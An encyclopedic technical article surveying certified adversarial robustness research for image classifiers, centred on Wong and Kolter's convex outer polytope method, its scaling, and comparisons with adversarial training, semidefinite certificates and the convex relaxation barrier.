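# Certified and provable adversarial robustness research at Carnegie Mellon, 2017–2021

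## Adversarial examples and what a certificate promises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Research on certified robustness seeks mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture. Between 2017 and 2021, Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed several of the main methods. The group included Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen and received part of its funding from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence.

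The term "adversarial examples" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

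Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε shifts the total most by raising or lowering each one according to the sign of its weight. The total then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the same small change per pixel has a larger effect on images with more pixels. For a small color photograph with 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the shift is about 3. Random noise has little effect because its changes mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this was enough to make them vulnerable.

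### Threat models and norm balls

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defense, but not the random numbers that a randomized defense will draw. A black-box attacker knows less, perhaps only the model's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses.

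The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows. Almost all work in this field uses a norm ball, the set of images x + δ for which the size of δ, measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker alter every value in the image at once, each by up to ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change: square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the root. An ℓ2 ball works like a budget, which the attacker can spend on a few pixels or spread thinly over many.

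Researchers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 means about eight levels out of 255. For the ℓ2 norm, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The same radius therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 color image by eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, or about 12 for a 224 × 224 image, a common size for larger photographs.

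### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's aim as a single min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, S the set of allowed changes, and L the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

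Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation set, PGD moves it back to the nearest point in the set. Adversarial training uses such an attack at every training step to generate adversarial examples against the current network, then updates the weights on those examples.

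Adversarial training works fairly well. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against their strongest attacks, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes. But if the attack used in training fails to find the worst change to an image, training reduces a loss that is lower than the true worst case. As evidence that PGD comes close, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conceded that this did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Their claim that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients is a conjecture with good experimental support. Kolter's group later made adversarial training need far less computation, but it is still an unproven defense.

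### Why broken defenses led to proofs

Many defenses from these years did much worse than adversarial training. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, looked effective until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it. They also evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still existed, but attacks that follow the gradient could no longer find them. Some of these defenses passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. Because the cleaned image looks almost the same as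 the original, the attackers ran the step as usual in the forward direction and treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. With this and two related techniques, they circumvented six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Four of the seven, on their own, ended at 0% accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD did not have this flaw and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure its inventors had reported.

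Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A list of failed attacks can't show that. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, first released in November 2017, Wong and Kolter (2018) described an arms race that the attackers were winning and offered instead a classifier with a provable bound on its error. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defenses, all of which had come with evaluations meant to anticipate a tailored attack.

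Empirical robustness is accuracy against the attacks that somebody has tried. A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction for one input is the same everywhere in a perturbation set, including at points that no known attack reaches. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. The robust error bound is the remaining share, an upper limit on the error that any allowed attack can cause.

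A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under a particular attack. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, PGD fools it on 30 of those, and a verification program certifies 45. The network then withstands every allowed attack on between 45 and 60 images. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower one.

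### Exact and conservative verification

Programs that produce certificates, called verifiers, are either exact or conservative, a distinction that shaped the Carnegie Mellon group's work. Given a network, an image and a radius, an exact (or complete) verifier either proves that no allowed change alters the prediction or reports that one does. A conservative (or incomplete) verifier may fail to certify a safe image, but neither kind may certify an unsafe one.

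Exact verification is hard because the typical unit in a network, the ReLU, passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the allowed changes could switch 50 such units either way, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations to rule out, about a quadrillion. Exact methods use general-purpose solvers that search these cases efficiently, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and those only after training that limited what the networks could learn. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that exact methods and the tighter conservative methods scale only to models of the size used for CIFAR-10.

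A conservative verifier avoids the search by reasoning about a larger and simpler set. If the answer is constant over the larger set, it is constant over the smaller one inside it. This approach is loose because the larger set may contain points that no real image could produce, and one bad point among them is enough to block the certificate. How much the looseness matters depends a great deal on training. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a paper from Matt Fredrikson's separate group at Carnegie Mellon, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that certification is mainly useful when the network is trained so that a fast, loose verifier works well on it. Wong and Kolter's first provable defense trained networks this way. Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, also withholds a certificate when it cannot establish robustness, but because it relies on random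 sampling, its certificates hold only with a very high probability that the user sets in advance.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same within a given radius of an input, but the prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would be certified for every input at any radius. Wong and Kolter noted this, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. Computing it requires the true labels, which are not available after deployment.

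Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude from this that a certificate gives no sign of whether an attack has taken place, because an altered image may lie in a region where the wrong answer is certifiable. They add that an attacker who can see certificates learns where not to search. But Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate at radius ε cannot be an adversarial example. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that the attacker moved the original image by no more than ε, in which case the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same label. A real attacker has no reason to respect that limit, and one who exceeds it can still end up with a certified wrong answer.

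The right answer may change even inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took a provably robust MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius, by an automated search and by hand, to make people read them as a different digit. The hand-made edits changed the human panel's label 88% of the time. The classifier kept the old label, as its certificate guaranteed, and agreed with the panel on only 12% of these images. At a radius of 0.3 the hand-made edits changed the panel's label only 26% of the time, so the problem arises when the radius is too large. It has hardly arisen for photographs, because nobody could train classifiers to be robust at large enough radii.

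Certified radii are usually too small. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that randomized smoothing typically certifies radii smaller than changes a person would not notice. Other attacks do not fit in a small ℓ∞ ball. Wong and Kolter mention rotations, shifts and a pair of manufactured glasses that fooled a face-recognition system. Mangal and colleagues grant that the norm ball is too weak a model of an attacker because real attackers do not keep to it, and too strong because it gives them control of every pixel. They defend it as a minimum requirement that one can at least write down. Tramèr and colleagues support that defense, perhaps unintentionally, by proving that constructing a distance measure that perfectly matches human judgment is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

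Finally, each certificate applies to only one input. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set is a rough estimate of how often similar images will get a certificate, but it cannot be used to predict whether a particular new image will. Mangal and colleagues give a theorem for this weaker claim: the certified accuracy over a whole population of images is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the radius, provided that images of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that true labels do not change inside the ball. The altered digits show that the second condition can fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, certified accuracy over the population is at most 1.5 percentage points below the measured figure, with 99% confidence, when the test set has 10,000 images. With 500 images, a common number for computationally demanding methods on ImageNet (a large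 collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the margin is nearly 7 points.

Anyone who wants a guarantee for a new image has to run the verifier on it. If the verifier cannot certify the image, the system can reject it or pass it to a person. Either way, an attacker can make the system less useful by altering ordinary images so that they cannot be certified, even without causing a misclassification.

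## The convex outer polytope: training against a provable bound

Wong and Kolter built a conservative verifier efficient enough to run at every training step, then trained networks to pass it. The verifier handles networks of linear layers (including convolutions) and ReLUs, and it covers input changes within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

### The outputs an attacker can reach

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. As an attacker moves an image around inside the norm ball, the scores move too. Wong and Kolter called the set of all score combinations that the attacker can reach the adversarial polytope. To certify an image of a 3, a verifier has to establish that no point in this set gives another digit a higher score than the 3. For each wrong class, it needs the smallest value over the set of

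margin = score of the true class − score of the wrong class

If the smallest margin is positive for all nine wrong digits, no allowed change alters the prediction.

The adversarial polytope of a ReLU network has flat sides but is usually not convex, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at a point that is not the lowest. Finding the true minimum takes an integer program with one binary variable for each hidden unit, recording whether the unit is on or off. Even the small MNIST network in the paper has about 4,800 hidden units.

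Wong and Kolter instead searched a larger convex set, the "convex outer adversarial polytope" of their title, which contains the adversarial polytope. The minimum over the larger set can't be higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the true minimum is too, and the image is safe.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

The linear layers are already convex, so only the ReLUs need relaxing. Let t be the input to a ReLU unit and z its output, and suppose that t stays between ℓ and u for every allowed change to the image. If ℓ ≥ 0, the unit is always on and z = t. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and z = 0. Both rules are linear, so the relaxation keeps them as they are.

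The remaining units are undecided: ℓ is negative, u is positive, and the attacker may be able to switch the unit. Here the graph of the ReLU has a bend at zero. Wong and Kolter replaced the bent line with the smallest convex shape that contains it, a triangle with corners at (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u(t − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

For a unit with ℓ = −1 and u = 3, an input of 0 produces an output of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. The wider the range between ℓ and u, the larger this error can be. An exact verifier called PLANET had already used the same triangle to speed up its search, and the new step was to train networks with it.

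Replacing every undecided ReLU with a triangle makes all the constraints linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which off-the-shelf software can solve.

A very small network is enough to show what the relaxation loses. It has one input x, which starts at 0 and which the attacker may move anywhere between −ε and ε. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the margin is

0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

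The last two terms cancel, so the margin is 0.3 whatever the attacker does. But the linear program has a separate triangle for each hidden unit and doesn't require the two outputs to be equal. At x = 0, the first triangle allows an output as low as 0 and the second an output as high as ε/2, so the smallest margin in the linear program is 0.3 − ε/2. At ε = 0.4 this is 0.1 and the certificate holds. For ε ≥ 0.6 the bound is no longer positive, and the verifier can't certify the network even though it is safe at every radius.

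The same thing happens with less artificial networks. Kolter's group, writing as Locus Lab (2019), trained an ordinary network with 100 hidden units to separate twelve points in a plane and ran the linear program on each point. It certified eight. For three of the other four, the boundary between the classes cut through the square of allowed changes, so no verifier could have certified them. A plot of the boundary showed that the fourth was safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. The group wrote that the relaxation, used directly like this, is far too loose to be useful for typical networks trained on real data.

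### Bounding the linear program with one backward pass

Solving a linear program for each image and each wrong class at every training step would be far too slow, so Wong and Kolter used duality. Every linear program that minimizes something has a dual, a second linear program that maximizes over different variables. Any values that satisfy the dual's constraints give a number no higher than the original program's minimum. A verifier can therefore use any convenient values that satisfy the constraints, without looking for the best ones, and still get a valid lower bound on the margin.

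When they worked out the dual of their program, it took the form of a computation that runs through the network from the outputs back to the inputs. It starts with −1 for the true class and +1 for the wrong class. At each linear layer, it multiplies the current values by the transposed weight matrix. At each ReLU, it does the following:

- If the unit is always off, the value becomes 0.
- If the unit is always on, the value passes through unchanged.
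- If the unit is undecided, a positive value is multiplied by u/(u − ℓ), and a negative value by a factor α that the user may set anywhere between 0 and 1.

This computation is the same as backpropagation, which deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, except in how it treats undecided units. Wong and Kolter usually set α to u/(u − ℓ) as well, so that positive and negative values are multiplied by the same factor. This loosens the bound somewhat, but it reduces the backward pass to a chain of matrix multiplications that the program can reuse for every margin it needs to bound.

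Write ν̂ for the values that arrive at a ReLU during this backward pass, ν for the values that leave it, and ν̂₁ for the values that finally arrive at the input. The lower bound on the margin is then

J = − Σ b·ν − x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ·max(ν, 0)

where b stands for the constants that each layer adds and the last sum runs over undecided units only. The first two terms give the margin at the original image, computed as though each undecided unit were a straight line through zero with slope u/(u − ℓ). The third term subtracts the most that an attacker can take away from such a linear function, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes. Goodfellow and his co-authors had used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. The last term is the penalty for undecided units. Since ℓ is negative for these units, each one with a positive ν lowers the bound.

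In the one-input example, both hidden units have ℓ = −ε and u = ε, so the factor is ½. The network's only output is the margin, so the pass starts from −1 and gives −1 and +1 at the two hidden units. Halving these gives −½ and +½, which cancel at the input, so the terms with x and ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ disappear. The constant 0.3 and a penalty of −ε × ½ from the second unit remain, giving 0.3 − ε/2, the same as the linear program. On larger networks, fixing α in advance generally makes the bound looser than the linear program's.

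Other researchers soon developed methods that push linear bounds forward through the network instead, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and Neurify. Locus Lab described them as virtually identical to this algorithm.

### Bounds on the hidden units

All of this depends on knowing ℓ and u for every hidden unit. They are easy to compute in the first layer, where each unit receives a weighted sum of the input values. Changing each value by at most ε can change that sum by at most ε times the total of the absolute values of the weights.

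For deeper layers, Wong and Kolter treated each hidden unit as the output of a shorter network ending at that unit. They applied the same dual bound once for the unit's lowest possible value and once for its highest. The bounds for one layer determine which of its units are undecided, and the computation for the next layer uses that information.

A method that takes less computation tracks only an interval for each unit and assumes that every unit can be anywhere in its interval regardless of the others. In the one-input example, this gives a margin of 0.3 − ε, because one ReLU can be at 0 while the other is at ε, so the certificate already fails at ε = 0.3. The intervals get looser with depth. Wong and Kolter tested them on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and an ε of 0.05. The first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85. The convex outer polytope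 matched this range closely, but the interval method gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. The convex polytope also became much too large when they raised ε to 0.25, because more units were undecided.

They concluded that interval bounds were of little use for robust classification. That was too pessimistic, because they had tested the bounds on a network that wasn't trained for them. By 2019 Locus Lab acknowledged that a careful version of interval bounds could be competitive.

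The tighter bounds require more computation. Computing ‖ν̂₁‖₁ for every hidden unit means building a large matrix explicitly, which takes at least one pass through the network for each input value. A deep layer with many undecided units needs further passes. An MNIST digit has 784 input values, and a 224 × 224 color photograph has about 150,000. Wong and Kolter called the method in this form completely infeasible for ImageNet.

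### Training on the bound

Ordinary training uses a loss, usually cross-entropy, that depends only on the differences between scores and rises when a wrong class gains on the right one. Wong and Kolter replaced each difference with its worst-case value according to the dual bound. They proved that the resulting robust loss is at least as high as the ordinary loss at any point in the norm ball. The min-max problem of adversarial training then becomes a plain minimization:

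min over θ of Σ L(−J(x), y)

J(x) is the list of margin bounds for image x, one for each class, with zero for the true class. Every step in computing the robust loss, including ℓ and u, is differentiable, so standard software can train the weights to minimize it. Even when every margin bound is exact, the robust loss can be slightly higher than the true worst-case loss, because the attacker's best change to the image for one wrong class may not be the best for another.

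Adversarial training, by contrast, minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argued that this can mislead training. The loss looks lowest where the underestimate is furthest from the truth, so the optimizer may settle on weights that merely make the attack fail. When training minimizes an upper bound instead, weights for which the bound is loose have a high loss, and training tends to move away from them.

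A bound that certifies almost nothing on ordinary networks can still be useful during training. When Locus Lab trained a network on twelve points using the dual bound, which is looser than the linear program, all twelve points received a certificate.

Training on the bound is harder than ordinary training, but raising the radius ε gradually helps. On a dataset of house-number photographs, Wong and Kolter raised ε in even steps from 0.001 to 0.01 over the first 50 of 100 passes through the training images.

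### Results on four datasets

The main experiment used MNIST with ε = 0.1 and a small network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 units and an output layer. After robust training, the network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered test digits. PGD raised the error to 4.11%, and the robust error bound was 5.82%, so no attack within that radius can make the network misclassify more than 582 of the 10,000 test images. The same architecture with standard training had a bound of 100%, so the verifier could not certify any test digit.

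Wong and Kolter also tested their method on three other datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. HAR (human activity recognition) contains smartphone sensor readings labeled with activities such as walking or sitting. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ε | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, robust training | Error under PGD, robust training | Robust error bound, robust training |
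|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For SVHN, the text of the paper gives the bound as 42.09% instead of the 40.67% in its results table.

Training for the guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and on Fashion-MNIST the test error more than doubled. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting there and suspected that the network was too small. They drew a similar conclusion for SVHN. The SVHN radius is also very small, about two and a half pixel levels out of 255.

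On HAR the bound was almost exact. In a separate series of runs with a single hidden layer of 500 units, they varied ε from 0.05 to 1 and compared the bound with the error caused by FGSM, a weak attack. The two never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. On random networks the bound had become looser as ε grew, but here training kept it tight. Accuracy fell instead, with the error on unaltered data rising from 9% at ε = 0.05 to 48% at 0.25. At ε = 1, the test error, the FGSM error and the bound were all 81.80%, as they would be for a network that gave every input the same label.

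On MNIST the gap between the 4.11% error that PGD achieved and the 5.82% bound was larger, leaving 171 images that were neither attacked successfully nor proved robust. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) verified networks exactly, including an MNIST network with the same design and training method. On that network, their program took about 3.5 seconds per image on average and never timed out. For more than half of the images, it did not have to search over the on-off states of undecided units. Training on the convex bound evidently also made the network easy to verify exactly.

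Tjeng and colleagues reported an exact error of 4.38% at ε = 0.1 for an MNIST classifier that is very probably this one. If so, PGD missed only 27 vulnerable images, and the convex bound failed to certify 144 images that were safe.

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The first version of the paper, from November 2017, reported ten hours and a bound of 8.4%. The group's next paper, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), lowered the MNIST bound to 3.1%.

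### Flagging suspicious inputs

Wong and Kolter pointed out that the verifier can still be used as a detector after deployment, when there are no true labels. The system classifies a new image, then runs the verifier with the predicted class in place of the true one. If any margin bound is not positive, it flags the image as possibly adversarial.

Within the threat model, the detector has no false negatives. If an altered image is misclassified, its correctly classified original lies within ε of it, so the altered image can't be certified.

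The detector raises a false alarm whenever a harmless image lies close to a class boundary or the bound is too loose to certify it. Wong and Kolter did not report how often this happens, but their other figures give a range. On MNIST, 5.82% of the test images were either misclassified or uncertified, and 1.80% were misclassified. The detector would flag the 4.02% that were classified correctly but not certified, and it might also flag misclassified ones, so it would flag between 4.02% and 5.82% of unaltered digits. The same calculation for SVHN, with the bound from the results table, gives between 20% and 41%, which would be too many for most uses. With an ordinary MNIST network, the detector would flag every digit that the network classifies correctly.

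### The semidefinite alternative

Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford released a trainable certificate a few days before Wong and Kolter released theirs. The Stanford certificate also covers ℓ∞ changes but applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

Raghunathan and colleagues started from the slopes of the margin, which measure how fast it changes as each input value changes. If the absolute values of the slopes never add up to more than G anywhere in the norm ball, no allowed change can shift the margin by more than ε × G. In a network with one hidden layer, the slopes depend on the image only through which hidden units are on. To find G, the researchers therefore ignored the image and looked for the largest sum over all possible settings of the units, including settings no nearby image would produce.

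That is still a hard problem, and it resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a good approximation to MAXCUT with semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Raghunathan and colleagues adapted their method and used duality to reduce each training step to finding the largest eigenvalues of a few matrices. Any values of the dual variables again give a valid bound.

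The resulting limit on G is the same for all images, so 45 computations, one for each pair of digits, are enough for the whole test set. Wong and Kolter's bound has to be computed separately for every image, but it can use the fact that some units are always on or always off near that image.

With 500 hidden units, the semidefinite method produced an MNIST network with a test error of 4.2% and a robust error bound of 35% at ε = 0.1. The first version of Wong and Kolter's paper contrasted the 35% with its own bound of about 8% and suggested that the semidefinite method led to worse networks. Most of that difference probably came from the architecture. Raghunathan and colleagues obtained from them a network with the same 500 hidden units that they had trained on the linear bound, and evaluated both networks with both verifiers:

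| Training method | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear | 22% | 93% | 26% |

When both networks had the same architecture, the linear method's bound was 26%, much closer to 35%. The network with the weaker guarantee was also more robust to PGD attacks.

Each verifier certified almost no images on the network trained with the other method, although PGD fooled neither network on more than 22% of the images. The bounds of 93% and 99% therefore reflect a mismatch between network and verifier more than weakness in the network. Raghunathan and colleagues called the two approaches complementary and noted that, in theory, neither bound is always tighter than the other.

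The linear bound's practical advantage was that it worked for deeper networks, including convolutional ones. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) extended the semidefinite approach to any number of layers and produced much tighter certificates than the linear bound, even on some networks trained for a different bound. But according to Locus Lab, that version could not be used during training. Zhang (2020) proved in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that the semidefinite certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually conservative for several hidden layers.

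## Scaling the convex bound and where it stopped

Wong and Kolter's first method could train a network with about 4,800 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, but the computation it required grew too quickly for much larger networks. In 2018 they tried to remove that limit in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, written with Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence.

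The bound takes a lot of computation because its sums of absolute values, such as ‖ν̂₁‖₁, and its penalty for undecided units require many passes through the dual network (the modified backward pass that produces the bound), while the linear terms require only one. In the worst case, time and memory grow with the square of the number of hidden units. In one test, the exact computation for a single convolutional layer ran out of memory on a graphics card at roughly 50,000 hidden units.

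### Estimating the bound with random vectors

The remedy was to estimate the sums of absolute values instead of computing them exactly. The estimate uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If independent standard Cauchy numbers are multiplied by weights and added, the total has the same distribution as one standard Cauchy number multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 3 and −4, for example, the total is distributed like one standard Cauchy number times 7. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has a median of 1, so the absolute value of the total has a median of 7, which is the required sum.

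In practice, the program fills r vectors with random Cauchy numbers, sends them through the dual network, and takes the median absolute result for each unit:

‖ν̂₁‖₁ ≈ median( |ν̂₁ · R₁|, …, |ν̂₁ · Rᵣ| )

The penalty term is estimated the same way, because max(ν, 0) is half of |ν| plus half of ν. The random vectors estimate the first half, and one ordinary pass gives the second. The number of passes is now fixed at r plus one for any network size, so computation grows only linearly with the number of hidden units. In the single-layer test, computing the estimate for 4.2 million units took under a second.

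An estimate can fall below the true value, so it cannot certify robustness. The group used it only for training and computed the exact bound at test time, when the program no longer has to store gradients. For networks too large even for that, they derived a version of the bound that holds with a chosen probability. On the small MNIST network, this requires 6,572 estimates to all be right. For 99% confidence that they are, the program needs ten sets of 200 random vectors and has to inflate each estimate by about 28%, which loosens the certificate.

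Random projections reduced accuracy only slightly. At ε = 0.1, the small MNIST network had a robust error bound of 4.48% when retrained with the exact bound and 4.99% with 50 random vectors. Even ten vectors gave a comparable test error, and a pass through the training data then took less than a minute and 700 MB of memory. The older method had needed hours of training and gigabytes of memory.

### A dual for each layer

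The first method covered only networks in which each layer feeds only the next. By then, most leading image classifiers were residual networks, or ResNets, in which skip connections carry a layer's output past several others and add it back later.

Wong and his co-authors used the Fenchel conjugate to derive a separate dual for each type of layer. The conjugate of a function f at slope y is the largest value of x·y − f(x) over all x. Upper bounds on each layer's conjugate combine into a lower bound on the whole network's margin, so a program can assemble the dual layer by layer, much as deep-learning software assembles gradients. A skip connection stays in the dual network but runs in the opposite direction. Linear layers add no looseness to the bound, and ReLUs add the same looseness as in the earlier triangle relaxation.

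The approach also covers batch normalization, a common step that rescales the inputs of each layer, if the scaling is fixed. But batch normalization tends to center a unit's input around zero, where a small change can switch a ReLU on or off. The group found that batch normalization could speed up training while making the bound worse.

### Larger networks and unused weights

With both techniques, the group trained networks on CIFAR-10. All of the errors below are for single networks trained with 50 random vectors.

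| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Time per training pass | Robust error bound, 2/255 | Test error, 2/255 | Robust error bound, 8/255 | Test error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 0.2 million | 48 s | 52.75% | 38.91% | 79.25% | 72.24% |
| Large | 62,464 | 2.5 million | 466 s | 46.59% | 31.28% | 83.43% | 80.56% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 4.2 million | 1,685 s | 46.11% | 31.72% | 78.22% | 71.33% |

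This was a large improvement on the previous best bound at 2/255, which was 80% and came from other researchers. The group wrote that their networks were more than ten times larger than any earlier ones with such guarantees. In a footnote, they acknowledged the irony that a paper with "scaling" in its title stopped at CIFAR-10.

Larger networks improved the bound much less than one would expect. The ResNet took more than three times as long to train as the large network and improved the bound at 2/255 by half a percentage point. At 8/255, the large network did worse than the small one. On MNIST, widening a network improved the bound up to a point, then made it worse.

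The group attributed the problem to the bound itself. In a network with one hidden layer, the bound subtracts ε times a sum of absolute values of products of weights. Minimizing the robust loss therefore acts like a penalty of strength ε on the size of the weights. Penalties on absolute values tend to set many weights to exactly zero, and the group reported that many filters in their trained networks had become zero, so the networks did not use their full capacity. This would also explain the high error on unaltered images, which was 71% for the best single network at ε = 8/255.

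They responded by training a cascade of networks. After training the first, they removed the training images it could certify, trained a second on the rest, and repeated the process. For a new image, the cascade returns the label from the first network that certifies it. The cascade lowered the ResNet's reported error bound at 2/255 from 46.11% to 36.41%, but raised the error on unaltered images from 31.72% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the best cascade had an error bound of 3.13%.

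The cascade figures are not true upper limits on the error, however, because one network's certificate does not guarantee the cascade's answer. Suppose the first network calls a photograph of a cat a dog but cannot certify that answer, and the second network certifies "cat". The cascade answers "cat", and the image counts as certified. An attacker may still be able to change the photograph, within ε, so that the first network certifies "dog" and the cascade answers wrongly. This can happen only to images that an earlier network misclassifies, but there are many of those on CIFAR-10. The single-network bounds, 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 3.67% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, do hold against every allowed attack.

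The group also trained networks against ℓ2 changes, using Gaussian random vectors in place of Cauchy ones. They chose the radius so that the ℓ2 ball had about the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, which gave 36/255 for CIFAR-10. Their formula gives 36/255 only if each image is counted as 1,024 values, one per pixel. Counting all three color channels gives about 62/255. The smaller radius remained in use, and *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports results for it.

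### The convex relaxation barrier

The dual bound is looser than the linear program behind it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues tested whether solving that program exactly would certify many more images.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" shows that a single framework covers the known verifiers that relax the network to a linear program, including those that work through the dual. For ReLU networks, it also computes the exact optimum within the framework, which no verifier of this type can beat. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and covered networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, some trained normally and some trained to be robust. The exact optimum did little to close the gap between the error that PGD causes and the upper bound on error that existing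 verifiers can prove. Most of the looseness therefore comes from the triangle relaxation of each ReLU, and better algorithms for the same relaxation can't remove it.

The small network from the previous section, with a margin of 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), has the same problem, because even the exact linear program gives a bound below its true margin.

A verifier can get past the barrier by using more information than one unit's input range. Semidefinite certificates do this by relating pairs of units, but they require much more computation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a relaxation that still handles one ReLU at a time but uses each of its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. A fast verifier based on this relaxation outperformed the best possible verifier that uses the triangle relaxation.

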